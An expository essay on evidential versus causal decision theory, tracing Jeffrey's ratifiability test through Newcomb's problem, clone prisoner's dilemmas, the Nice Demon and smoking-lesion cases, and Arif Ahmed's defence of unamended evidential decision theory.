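# Arif Ahmed's case against adding Jeffrey's ratifiability test to evidential decision theory

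## Newcomb's problem and two ways of valuing an act

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational choice is the act that would be the best news. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed states the rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability, developed the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In the second edition (1983), he added a condition called ratifiability, which requires, roughly, that a choice still look best once you suppose you have made it. Ahmed defends the theory without this condition in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

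According to the rival theory, causal decision theory (CDT), you should pick the act that you expect to have the best effects. Good news and good effects usually go together, so the two theories usually agree. Jeffrey added his condition because of a puzzle in which they disagree.

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and philosophers mostly know it from Robert Nozick's 1969 paper. You have two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing or left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. You know all of this, and nobody will touch the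 boxes again before you choose.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The rows are acts, the options you can make true by choosing. The columns are states, ways the rest of the world might be that, together with your act, determine what you get. Your credence in a state is how confident you are that it obtains, from 0 to 1. The conditional probability of a state given an act, P(S|A), is how confident you are in the state supposing you perform the act. It equals your credence that the state obtains and you perform the act, divided by your credence that you perform the act.

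Decision theorists combine these credences with values by taking an average. In Ahmed's introductory example, you must bet a dollar on one of two horses. A win is worth 8 to you on the first horse and 10 on the second, and a loss is worth nothing. You are 75% confident that the first horse will win. The expected value of backing the first is 8 × 0.75 = 6 and that of backing the second is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so you back the first. EDT and CDT agree here because your bet neither affects the race nor gives you any evidence about who will win it. In Newcomb's problem, your choice doesn't affect the contents of the box either, but it gives you strong evidence about them.

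### News value and causal expected utility

The two theories average over the same table with different weights. EDT ranks acts by news value:

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) · value(A&S)

CDT ranks them by causal expected utility:

U(A) = Σ P(S) · value(A&S)

In both formulas the sum runs over the states. The states in the second formula must be ones that your act cannot influence.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case through with a nine-in-ten predictor, letting value go by money. If you take one box, your credence that the million is there is 0.9. If you take both, it is 0.1. So:

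V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing is far better news, and a follower of EDT takes one box.

For U, write p for your credence, before you choose, that the million is in the box. Then:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

According to CDT, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the probability p that the opaque box is full. A follower of CDT therefore takes both, even when nearly certain of what the opaque box contains.

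The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this accurate for the theories to disagree, although philosophers' stories tend to feature a near-magical one. MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* sets the problem up for any amounts of money and any two conditional probabilities of a full box, one for each act. With Newcomb's amounts, V is higher for one-boxing when the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. A predictor equally reliable about both choices meets this condition if its accuracy is above 50.05%.

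If your act is no evidence about the state, then P(S|A) equals P(S) and the two formulas give the same number. Without the predictor, you should take both boxes on either theory. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains how the two values are related when they differ. The news value of an act is its causal expected utility recalculated on the supposition that you perform it. So the $900,000 is calculated on the opinion that the opaque box is probably full, and the $101,000 on the opinion that it is probably empty. A causal theorist thinks you should compare your options using a single opinion about the box, since you face the same box either way. An evidentialist thinks the opinion should change with the act, because the act is evidence and leaving it out would mean ignoring something you know.

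The states used to calculate U must be outside your influence, because otherwise U can be higher for one-boxing. Suppose you redraw the table with the columns "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. V is still $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. But if you put 0.9 and 0.1 into the formula for U as the unconditional probabilities of the new columns, you get the same two figures, so one-boxing comes out ahead in a supposedly causal calculation. This use of the formula is mistaken because you can influence which column is actual: the forecast has already been made, and your choice makes it right or wrong.

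To apply CDT, then, you need a view about what causes what before you can draw the table. EDT doesn't require this. In his biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, the decision theorist James Joyce lists among the distinctive features of Jeffrey's formula that it gives the same answer however you divide up the states and that it uses no causal notion, explicit or implicit. Many philosophers find causation obscure and would like to keep it out of the theory of choice. Ahmed also complains that CDT is harder to apply because its states have to be extremely detailed. Wolfgang Schwarz, who favours CDT, replies in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality* that this is because Ahmed takes as basic a ranking of propositions by how welcome they would be as news. If you start instead from a ranking by how good it would be if they were true, Schwarz argues, CDT is the easier theory to state. He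 does grant that EDT is conceptually simpler, and that simplicity is a large part of why Jeffrey wanted to save it.

### The dominance argument

Most people who take both boxes compare the outcomes in each column of the table rather than calculating anything. If the million is there, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing gets you $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Two-boxing gets you $1,000 more in either case, so they take both. This reasoning relies on the dominance principle: if one act has a better outcome than another in every state, you should choose it over the other. Brian Skyrms, who helped develop CDT, recalls in the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a book by Ellery Eells that Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between this principle and Jeffrey's theory.

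Nobody accepts dominance without restrictions, though. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, that in both cases she'd rather have had the fun of not studying, and so that she shouldn't study. This is a terrible argument because it ignores the fact that studying raises her chance of passing, so the dominance principle must be restricted to rule it out.

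The natural repair is to apply dominance only where the states are independent of the acts, but the two sides disagree about which kind of independence is required. States are causally independent of your acts if nothing you do influences them, and evidentially independent if learning what you do wouldn't change your credence in them. The student's exam result depends on her studying in both senses, so both sides can explain her mistake. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of your choice but not evidentially independent of it. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that Ahmed takes dominance to require evidential independence, while causal theorists take it to require only causal independence. The principle therefore doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem on Ahmed's reading, but on the causal reading it does apply and recommends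 taking both boxes.

So a two-boxer's appeal to dominance does little to persuade a committed evidentialist, as Weirich also concludes. Each side thinks the other is repeating some version of the student's error. To make progress, a causal theorist needs a reason for the causal reading that doesn't assume CDT.

The textbook chapter offers an argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box, wants you to be as rich as possible, and can signal which choice would pay you more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so you know her advice before she gives it. It seems perverse to go against the advice of someone who shares your aims and knows strictly more than you do. An evidentialist can answer that you have to choose on your own evidence rather than hers, and that on your evidence one-boxing is how people end up with a million.

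But this answer has an awkward consequence, which the same chapter sets as an exercise. A follower of EDT would pay £500 not to be told what is in the box. If you knew the contents, your act would no longer be evidence about them, so even EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Foreseeing that you will take both is bad news about what the predictor put there. You would therefore pay to stay ignorant, even though the information is accurate and bears directly on your choice. This is a real drawback of the theory, though it probably wouldn't convert anybody who already finds one-boxing obvious.

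Philosophers remain divided on the problem. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### What an evidentialist could do

By the early 1980s several philosophers had concluded that Jeffrey's theory gave the wrong answer and had written causal theories to replace it. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, calls Jeffrey's theory simple and elegant but charges it with "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means arranging to receive good news about something you can't control. He allows that many philosophers who understand the issues very well disagree about which choice is rational.

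The charge also applies to cases without predictors or boxes, and an evidentialist needs an answer for those too. In a later chapter titled *Decision*, Jeffrey describes Newcomb problems as those where you see your acts as mere symptoms of conditions that you would promote or prevent if you could. His example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who urged serious consideration of the hypothesis that one gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If you believed this, quitting would be good news about your genes but would do nothing for your health.

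Someone who wanted to remain an evidentialist had three options, all of which Sobel (1986) includes in a longer list of reactions to the problem in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. One is to accept the theory's verdict and take one box, which Sobel calls "stonewalling" and spends no time on. This leaves the theory unchanged, but the evidentialist has to deny what causal theorists find obvious about the boxes, and either accept similar advice in cases like the smoker's or explain why the theory doesn't give it there.

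Another option is to argue that an ideal agent who applies EDT properly will take both boxes after all. Eells (1982) is the best-known defender of this view, known as the tickle defence. Huttegger illustrates it with a literal tickle: suppose you feel one in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have noticed whether the tickle is there, your choice adds no evidence about the contents. Suppose that, having checked your finger and allowed for some doubt about the signal, you are 90% confident that the box is full, whichever act you choose. Then V is $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for two, so a follower of EDT takes both. Eells claims that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always plays the role of the tickle. On this view, whatever the predictor detected in you must have influenced your choice through these beliefs and desires, so by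 the time you choose, your act gives no further evidence about the contents. The defence leaves the formula for V unchanged, but its success depends on whether real or even ideal agents know themselves this well.

The remaining option, which Jeffrey took, is to keep V and add a condition that excludes one-boxing. According to Skyrms's preface, Jeffrey thought causal decision theory gave the right answer in Newcomb's problem, but he was unwilling to write causation into the evidential theory to get it. Ratifiability was supposed to recommend two-boxing without causal terms. Sobel suggests, following a remark of Eells, that Jeffrey may also have wanted a theory that works for people who lack the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires.

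Ahmed accepts one-boxing, so he doesn't need an amendment designed to avoid it. Like Jeffrey, he wants to keep causation out of the theory of choice, but he holds a stronger form of this view. His 2014 book begins with the sentence "Causality is a pointless superstition," though he argues there only for the "pointless" part. He grants that there are causal relations but argues that beliefs about them play no special role in decision.

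## Jeffrey's ratifiability test and where it breaks down

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey defines a ratifiable decision as, roughly, a decision to perform an act that has the highest news value by the probabilities you think you would have if you had finally decided on that act. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's shorter version, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

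*Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes the amended theory as having two stages. You first discard every act that isn't ratifiable, then pick the remaining act with the highest news value. The second stage is Jeffrey's old rule, so any difference from unamended EDT has to come from the first.

### How the test works

Jeffrey's test applies to each act separately. To test an act A, the agent supposes that her final decision is for A, updates her credences on that supposition, and uses them to calculate the news value of every available act, including A. A is ratifiable if no other act has a higher news value, even if another act ties with it.

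In symbols, write dA for the proposition that you finally decide on A. The news value of an act B on that supposition is:

V(B | dA) = Σ P(S | dA & B) · value(B&S)

A is ratifiable if V(A | dA) ≥ V(B | dA) for every alternative B.

This formula contains the probability of a state given that you decide on A and do B. If deciding on A were the same event as doing A, this combination would be impossible and calculating the conditional probability would require dividing by zero. So Jeffrey has to treat the decision as a separate event before the act, and allow a small chance that you fail to do what you decided. His examples are a stroke that stops a prisoner from confessing and a secret dose of truth serum that makes him confess after deciding not to. Changing your mind doesn't count as such a failure, because the decision in question is your final one. Sobel points out that decisions are the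 only new basic notion in the amended theory, and that they aren't a causal notion of the kind Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

To get two-boxing out of the test, Jeffrey also assumes that, for every state and every act B:

P(S | dA & B) = P(S | dA)

Philosophers say that the decision "screens off" the act from the state, meaning that once you know what you have decided, learning what you actually do gives you no further evidence about the state. This is fairly plausible in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor presumably worked out what you would decide. If you decide on one box and then knock into the table and end up holding both, the accident gives you no reason to doubt that the million is there.

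### The test applied to Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten about what people decide, and that decisions screen off acts. The test then gives these news values:

| Supposed final decision | Credence that the million is there | V(one box) | V(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Two boxes | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Taking both boxes looks better than taking one, whether you suppose that you have decided on one box or on both. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act, so the second stage has no other acts to compare it with.

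Unamended EDT compares the $900,000 in the top row with the $101,000 in the bottom row. Under the ratifiability test, you compare only figures in the same row, where your opinion about the box is the same for both acts. Causal theorists had insisted on comparing acts this way, and Jeffrey seemed to have found a way to do it without mentioning causes.

### Slips that match

The weak point of the test is its screening-off assumption. Jeffrey himself reported a case in which it fails, a version of the prisoner's dilemma that he credited to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. You and another prisoner must decide separately whether to confess. If you both confess, you each serve 4 years, and if neither of you does, you each serve 1. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 10. You care only about your own sentence, and the other prisoner is so like you (a clone, say) that you're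 nearly sure he will decide as you do.

Confessing gets you a shorter sentence whatever the clone does, so CDT recommends it. Unamended EDT recommends silence, because your silence is a sign that he is silent too. If your slips have nothing to do with his, the test agrees with CDT. Once you have decided to confess, you're nearly sure that he will confess, so you expect 4 years if you confess and 10 if you don't. If you have instead decided on silence, you expect 1 year if you stay silent and none if you confess. Confessing gives the shorter expected sentence in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable decision.

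In van Fraassen's variant, whatever would make you slip would probably make the clone slip too. Suppose slips are rare, but if you slip, there is a 90% chance that he does too. If you decide to confess and do so, you still expect about 4 years. If you decide to confess but slip and stay silent, he is probably silent too, and you expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years. Confessing is therefore unratifiable. If you decide to stay silent, silence means about 1 year, while slipping and confessing means 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 years. Silence is therefore the only ratifiable act, so the amended theory again gives the advice that Jeffrey wanted to get rid of.

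The problem arises even if the slips match far less often than this. With these prison sentences, silence passes the test when the chance of a matching slip is at least a quarter, and confessing fails only when that chance is above two thirds. If the chance is between a quarter and two thirds, both acts pass, and silence has the higher news value. A one-in-four chance of a matching slip is therefore enough to make the amended theory recommend silence, which the amendment was meant to prevent.

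Jeffrey thought van Fraassen's variant more plausible than the original. Sobel doubts this, because it is hard to see why you would expect a stroke or a dose of truth serum to affect both prisoners at once. He still thinks the mere possibility of the case refutes the test as a general solution, but he offers another case that he considers more natural.

You are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you're nearly sure that it has sold out. You also believe that the cinema flashes a subliminal "POPCORN!!!" on the screen when, and only when, there is some left, and that you will go to the lobby only if the signal influences you. Going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Sobel thinks it plain that you should stay in your seat. But suppose you have decided to stay and then learn that you are going anyway. The likely explanation is that the signal influenced you, so there probably is popcorn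 and going looks better, which makes staying unratifiable. If you have instead decided to go, there probably is popcorn, and if you then failed to go, the cause would most likely be something unrelated to the popcorn, such as a stroke. Going still looks better, so it is ratifiable.

This case is better than the clone case in one respect, because the story itself explains why a slip would be evidence. But it relies on Sobel's assumption that you could walk to the lobby intentionally without having decided to. Someone who thinks intentional action always involves a decision could reject that assumption.

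The clone case convinced Jeffrey that the test doesn't always work. According to Sobel, he defended the test in a 1981 paper but had changed his mind by the time he was finishing the 1983 edition. In its preface, Jeffrey claims to get the right solutions in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, and Sobel suspects that he added the bracketed words at the last minute.

### A definition that doesn't depend on slips

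Skyrms offers a more precise definition that avoids the problem of matching slips. Instead of supposing a decision and asking what you would learn from a different act, you suppose the act itself, update your credences in the states, and then leave them alone while you compare the alternatives. Write U(B|A) for the causal expected utility of B calculated with those credences:

U(B|A) = Σ P(S|A) · value(B&S)

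An act A is ratifiable if U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A) for every alternative B. U(A|A) equals V(A), so news value still correctly measures the act under test, though not its alternatives. Two-boxing is again the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. In the clone case, only confessing is ratifiable, because the definition does not use slips.

But you can use this definition only if you have already judged which states your acts don't causally influence. If you took the states to be "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", one-boxing would pass by $900,000 to $101,000, and two-boxing would fail by the same figures.

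Skyrms concludes that the test is redundant as a way of getting causal answers out of Jeffrey's theory, because if you have the right states, you can put them into the formula for U and choose the act that scores highest. Shin (1991) reaches a related result in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*. He formalises Jeffrey's notion and shows that the same structure follows more directly from a theory of counterfactual beliefs, which are beliefs about what would be true if something else were true.

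This seems a serious problem for Jeffrey in particular. His definition contains no causal notions, but the answers it gives depend on what you believe about slips. Skyrms's definition doesn't depend on those beliefs, but applying it requires the causal judgements that Jeffrey wanted to avoid. Ratifiability may still be useful. Skyrms thinks its real importance lies elsewhere, partly in game theory, where an equilibrium is likewise a set of choices that nobody would want to change on learning what they were about to do.

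### The Nice Demon

A further hope behind Jeffrey's amendment was that V and U would agree by the time you act, even if they disagree when you start deliberating. Skyrms proves something close to this. If the act you choose stays ratifiable up to the moment of choice, and your conditional probabilities change continuously, then it has the highest U at that moment. But Skyrms also shows, with a case called the Nice Demon, that the two theories can still disagree about the alternatives.

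A demon has predicted which of two acts you'll perform and has arranged to reward you if the prediction is correct:

| | Demon predicted Act 1 | Demon predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

You are certain that the demon has correctly predicted your act. You start out 90% confident that you'll perform Act 1, and so 90% confident that the demon predicted it. V is 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. U is 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for Act 2. Both acts are ratifiable, since each is best if you suppose that you'll perform it. The evidential theory with the test therefore favours Act 2, which has the higher V, while CDT, applied to your opening credences, favours Act 1.

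Skyrms proved that no coherent model of deliberation in which conditional probabilities change continuously will make V and U agree in the limit from every coherent starting point. "Coherent" means that nobody could offer you a series of bets that you think are each fair but that together are bound to lose you money.

The Nice Demon case proves this. You begin with zero credence that the demon is wrong, and coherence requires that credence to stay at zero. If it rose, someone could first get a bet from you for free that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, then sell it back to you after the rise. So V is 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 throughout deliberation. If you end up certain of Act 1, U is 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2. If you end up certain of Act 2, U is 0 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. Either way, V and U differ for the act you reject, and if you end up certain of Act 1, they rank the acts in opposite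 orders.

This is only a weak objection to EDT by itself, because it is hard to see Act 2 as a blunder when you're certain that it will get you the larger prize. But the theorem counts against anyone who expected deliberation to make it unnecessary to choose between the theories. Skyrms concedes that it may not be decisive even against them, since a defender could say that the right kind of rational agent would never start with these credences.

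He also shows that enough self-knowledge removes the conflict in Newcomb's problem. If you know in advance that you will maximise U, you must be certain that you'll take both boxes. One-boxing then has probability zero, so it has no news value to compare. This assumption can't hold in problems with no ratifiable option.

### Jeffrey's later view

Jeffrey eventually stopped trying to derive two-boxing from his theory and argued instead, in his chapter *Decision*, that Newcomb problems aren't genuine decision problems. In a note to the chapter, he admits that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases".

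He argues that in an ordinary decision, your credences in the acts change as you deliberate, while the probability of each state given each act stays the same. Newcomb problems, he says, contain too much information for this to happen. Suppose you are told that the box is full for 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers, and also that 90% of the people who face a full box take only that one. These three figures imply that your probability of one-boxing is exactly one half, so you can't become more confident of either choice without giving up one of the figures. But the usual version of the story includes only the first two, which leave the probability of your act open.

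His treatment of Fisher's smoking gene doesn't depend on that third figure. Suppose you are 30% confident that you have the bad version of the gene. If you have it, you are 90% likely to go on smoking and 20% likely to get cancer. If you have the good version, those probabilities are 50% and 1%. Your credence that you'll get cancer is then about 9.3% given that you smoke and 2.5% given that you quit. But if you learned which version you had, smoking would no longer be evidence of cancer, and both credences would be 20% or both would be 1%. The gene influences both your choice and your risk of cancer. Jeffrey concludes that you are mostly discovering how your mind is already made up, rather than making it up. He compares Newcomb problems to Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs back to its starting point, where every step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

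Joyce disagrees. His "evidential autonomy thesis" of 2007, quoted by Liu and Price (2019) in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, is that while you are deliberating, you may ignore any evidence you have about what you are likely to do. His reason is that beliefs about your own present decisions tend to make themselves true. Your growing confidence that you'll take both boxes, for example, is itself evidence that you will. On this view, statistics about people like you can't fix the probability of your act in advance, and you still have a real decision to make in Newcomb's problem.

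Joyce also thinks that Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability weren't compelling. This doesn't help an evidentialist, because Joyce holds that valid arguments from ratifiability implicitly presuppose CDT. The clone case suggests why someone might think so. For confessing to pass the test, you have to set aside the evidence that a slip would give you about the clone, and the obvious reason to do so is that your slip has no effect on him. Jeffrey could correctly reply that some people have credences on which decisions screen off acts, and that the test works for them without any talk of causes. But the theory would then recommend two-boxing only to people who happened to have such credences.

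### Agreement through deliberation

Huttegger tries to recover part of what Jeffrey wanted by changing the model of deliberation rather than adding a test. Huttegger starts from an earlier model by Skyrms, in which you become more confident that you'll two-box whenever two-boxing has the higher V, and less confident whenever one-boxing does. The correlation between your act and the contents of the box also shrinks as you approach certainty about what you'll do.

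If you start out undecided, one-boxing has the higher V, so you drift towards it and the correlation weakens. You stop when the difference between the two conditional probabilities of a full box has shrunk to 0.001, because both options then have equal V. At that point you are almost certain that you'll take one box, but you never become fully certain. If you start out confident enough that you'll two-box, you end up certain of it. So the model agrees with CDT only from some starting points.

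Huttegger thinks it is a mistake to tie the loss of correlation to certainty about the act. As you reflect, you keep learning about your own beliefs and desires, and you have no reason to stop when V is equal for both acts. In his model the correlation therefore keeps shrinking. Even if you lean towards one-boxing at first, the difference eventually falls below 0.001, V favours two-boxing, and you start to lean that way instead. By following news value throughout, you become certain that you'll take both boxes. Huttegger accepts that in many such models an agent who begins with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 never changes them. The agent in the Nice Demon case begins that way, so Skyrms's theorem still holds.

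The result holds only if reflection uses up the evidence that your act provides. It may not if you believe the predictor knows something about how you choose that you can't find out by examining your own beliefs and desires. The correlation can then remain strong enough for V to favour one box until the end of deliberation. Huttegger sees nothing obviously irrational in this belief. He says such an agent does not act "with integrity", because she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does. A follower of CDT could be in the same position and would still take both boxes, because U ignores the correlation. But Huttegger remarks that she might then be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

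## Ahmed's defence of evidential decision theory without the test

Ahmed doesn't want EDT to recommend two-boxing, and he seems to say little about the ratifiability test, which Jeffrey designed for that purpose. The index of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* has no entry for ratifiability. It lists Jeffrey mostly for his axioms and his account of credence, with a few references in the sections on Newcomb's problem and the tickle defence. According to Weirich, Ahmed takes his version of EDT from Jeffrey's book, and this version recommends one-boxing, so it must be Jeffrey's original rule without the test. Any argument of Ahmed's against the test is therefore largely a reconstruction from his defence of EDT without it.

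One footnote bears on the test. In a smoking case that van Fraassen suggested, a gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed answers that you are then really choosing between trying to smoke and not trying, rather than between smoking and not smoking, and that EDT permits trying because it is no evidence about the gene.

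If this answer holds generally, it causes trouble for Jeffrey's definition, which requires that you can decide on one act but perform another. That is impossible if your real options are only the attempts or decisions themselves. Skyrms's definition would still work, since it doesn't mention slips. This is an inference from the footnote, though, and Ahmed's wider argument suggests a simpler reason to leave the test out. He thinks unamended EDT mostly gives the advice causal theorists want in everyday cases. It doesn't in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the causal theorists are wrong there.

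### Smoking and the tickle defence

Ahmed's main everyday case is Smoking Lesion, which is similar to Fisher's gene example. Susan believes that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking doesn't cause cancer. She would rather smoke whether or not she gets cancer, but she cares far more about avoiding cancer. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke. EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion.

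Ahmed replies with a version of the tickle defence that has two premises. The first is that the lesion makes people smoke only by affecting the beliefs and desires they have before they decide. The second is that Susan knows her own current beliefs and desires well enough that she learns nothing new about them from her choice. It follows that her choice gives her no evidence about the lesion either.

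Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the lesion leads to smoking only by causing a craving, and that 1,000 people divide up like this:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 360 | 90 |
| Craving, doesn't smoke | 40 | 10 |
| No craving, smokes | 10 | 40 |
| No craving, doesn't smoke | 90 | 360 |

Suppose also that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, that cancer has a value of −100, and that smoking adds 1. If Susan knew only that she was one of the 1,000, smoking would be evidence that she had the lesion, since 370 of the 500 smokers have it, compared with 130 of the 500 non-smokers. V would then be 1 − 74 = −73 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, so according to EDT she should abstain.

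But Susan can tell whether she has the craving. If she does, her credence that she has the lesion is 80% whether she smokes (360 out of 450) or not (40 out of 50), so V is −79 for smoking and −80 for abstaining. If she doesn't, her credence is 20% either way, and V is −19 for smoking and −20 for abstaining. In both cases smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so even without a ratifiability condition, EDT permits her to smoke.

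The second premise is the weaker one. Ahmed, following Paul Horwich, suggests that people who didn't know their own credences and desires couldn't apply any decision theory. Schwarz thinks this is confused, because EDT only requires that your choice be the best one by your actual beliefs and desires, and you could meet that requirement without knowing what they are. Ahmed also suggests that Susan would discover her desire by deliberating, since in deciding to smoke she would become confident that she will. Schwarz answers that this comes too late. Until she has made up her mind, smoking is bad news, and once she is certain that she'll smoke, abstaining has no news value to compare.

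Ahmed's fallback argument requires less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT required Susan to abstain, and she knew that smoking was worse news and that she would abstain only for that reason. By abstaining she would then learn that she responds to bad news, which is no evidence about whether she has the lesion. So smoking wouldn't be worse news, which contradicts the assumption.

Schwarz tries to construct a case that escapes this argument. You believe that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that everyone with the gene prefers smoking with cancer to a healthy life without cigarettes. You don't have the gene or the desire, but you don't know this. Abstaining would be excellent news, so EDT recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. The fallback argument doesn't apply, because you don't know your own desires well enough to know which act is worse news. Schwarz isn't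 sure that the case is coherent, and it doesn't look very realistic, since people usually notice an overwhelming craving. He replies that a coherent case would be a problem for EDT, however rare it is.

### The predictor and the other prisoner

Eells thought both premises held in Newcomb's problem as well as in the lesion case, so he concluded that EDT recommends two-boxing without an amendment. Ahmed accepts one-boxing, so he can't apply the defence here. He can avoid doing so because the standard story specifies how often the predictor is right but not how it makes its predictions. Two people might want money equally and trust the predictor equally, yet choose differently because one considers what each choice indicates and the other considers what it causes. If the predictor can tell them apart, you can't learn what is in the box by examining your desires, and V is still higher for one-boxing.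 Ahmed therefore has to assume that Susan knows her desires well, but that someone facing the boxes doesn't already know everything about herself that the predictor detected.

Ahmed also admits that the defence fails in some realistic prisoner's dilemmas. In his version, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 in front of them, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. If Alice thinks that Bob not only wants the same things but also reasons as she does, knowing her own desires doesn't remove the correlation between their choices. Under EDT, she should leave the money if she is more than 50.05% confident that Bob will match her choice, whatever it is. Ahmed cites psychologists' findings that people tend to treat their own choices as a guide to other people's, and argues that this needn't be irrational.

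Schwarz thinks neither answer to this problem is obviously wrong. That helps Ahmed, but it makes his claim about realistic cases weaker than it first appears. Ahmed has shown only that EDT never gives clearly bad advice in them, not that it always agrees with CDT. Somebody who is sure Alice should take the $1,000 would still want an amendment, and Jeffrey's test would supply one as long as slips didn't match.

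Writers disagree about how common such problems are. Jack Spencer, reviewing *Newcomb's Problem*, a 2018 collection that Ahmed edited, suggests that they might also arise in monetary policy and first-past-the-post elections. The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) argues instead that nobody ever faces Newcomb's problem, and that anyone who believes they are facing it should reconsider. The post draws on José Luis Bermúdez to argue that Ahmed's way of matching the puzzle to real life stops it from being a decision problem.

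Schwarz thinks that to face the problem you only need to believe that someone has predicted your choice, and he describes how an experimenter might convince you. You have just taken a pill that briefly stops you forming memories. The experimenter says that you took the same pill and faced the same two boxes yesterday, and that today's opaque box contains $1,000 for your favourite charity only if you took one box then. You have watched the trick work on other people, who may be paid actors. Schwarz expects many people would be over 80% confident that the story was true. This seems to show that somebody could rationally face the problem, though not that anyone often does.

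### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Ahmed's main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version from a 2012 paper by Ahmed and Huw Price. Ahmed and Price argue that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, and that everyone can see this, so CDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option. They conclude that one-boxing is rational.

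If this argument works, the test replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Ahmed would have a good reason to reject the test even if Jeffrey had solved every problem about slips.

Causal theorists reply that one-boxers end up richer only because they had better options. Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?* that a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing by taking one. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, makes the point with a variant where an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who take one box get far richer than green-eyed people who take both, but nobody would infer that taking one box was wise. EDT also recommends taking both boxes in this variant, since people who know their own eye colour learn nothing about the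 opaque box from their choice.

Ahmed grants that two-boxing is better given whatever is in the box, but says that this "looks beside the point". He thinks causal theorists merely have an intuition that it matters how things would have gone if you had acted differently, and that the record of one-boxers and two-boxers counts heavily against that intuition. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, he also draws on Frankfurt cases, in which someone stands ready to make you do a certain thing if you show signs of doing otherwise, but you do it unprompted. The usual claim is that this person takes away your opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that causal theorists who accept this claim can't consistently say that the two-boxers had no opportunity to get more than $1,000. His argument has no force against causal theorists who reject the usual claim.

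The argument from riches may also count against EDT. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Betting on the Red Sox gets you $2 rather than $1 if you hear that you will win, and costs you $1 rather than $2 if you hear that you will lose. So someone who follows EDT always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who follows CDT bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

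Ahmed answers that what is foreseeable depends on what you know when you choose. Once you have heard the prediction, you can no longer use the overall averages to judge how your own bet will go, and given what you know, the Red Sox bet pays more. He says the same about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where EDT and CDT both recommend taking both.

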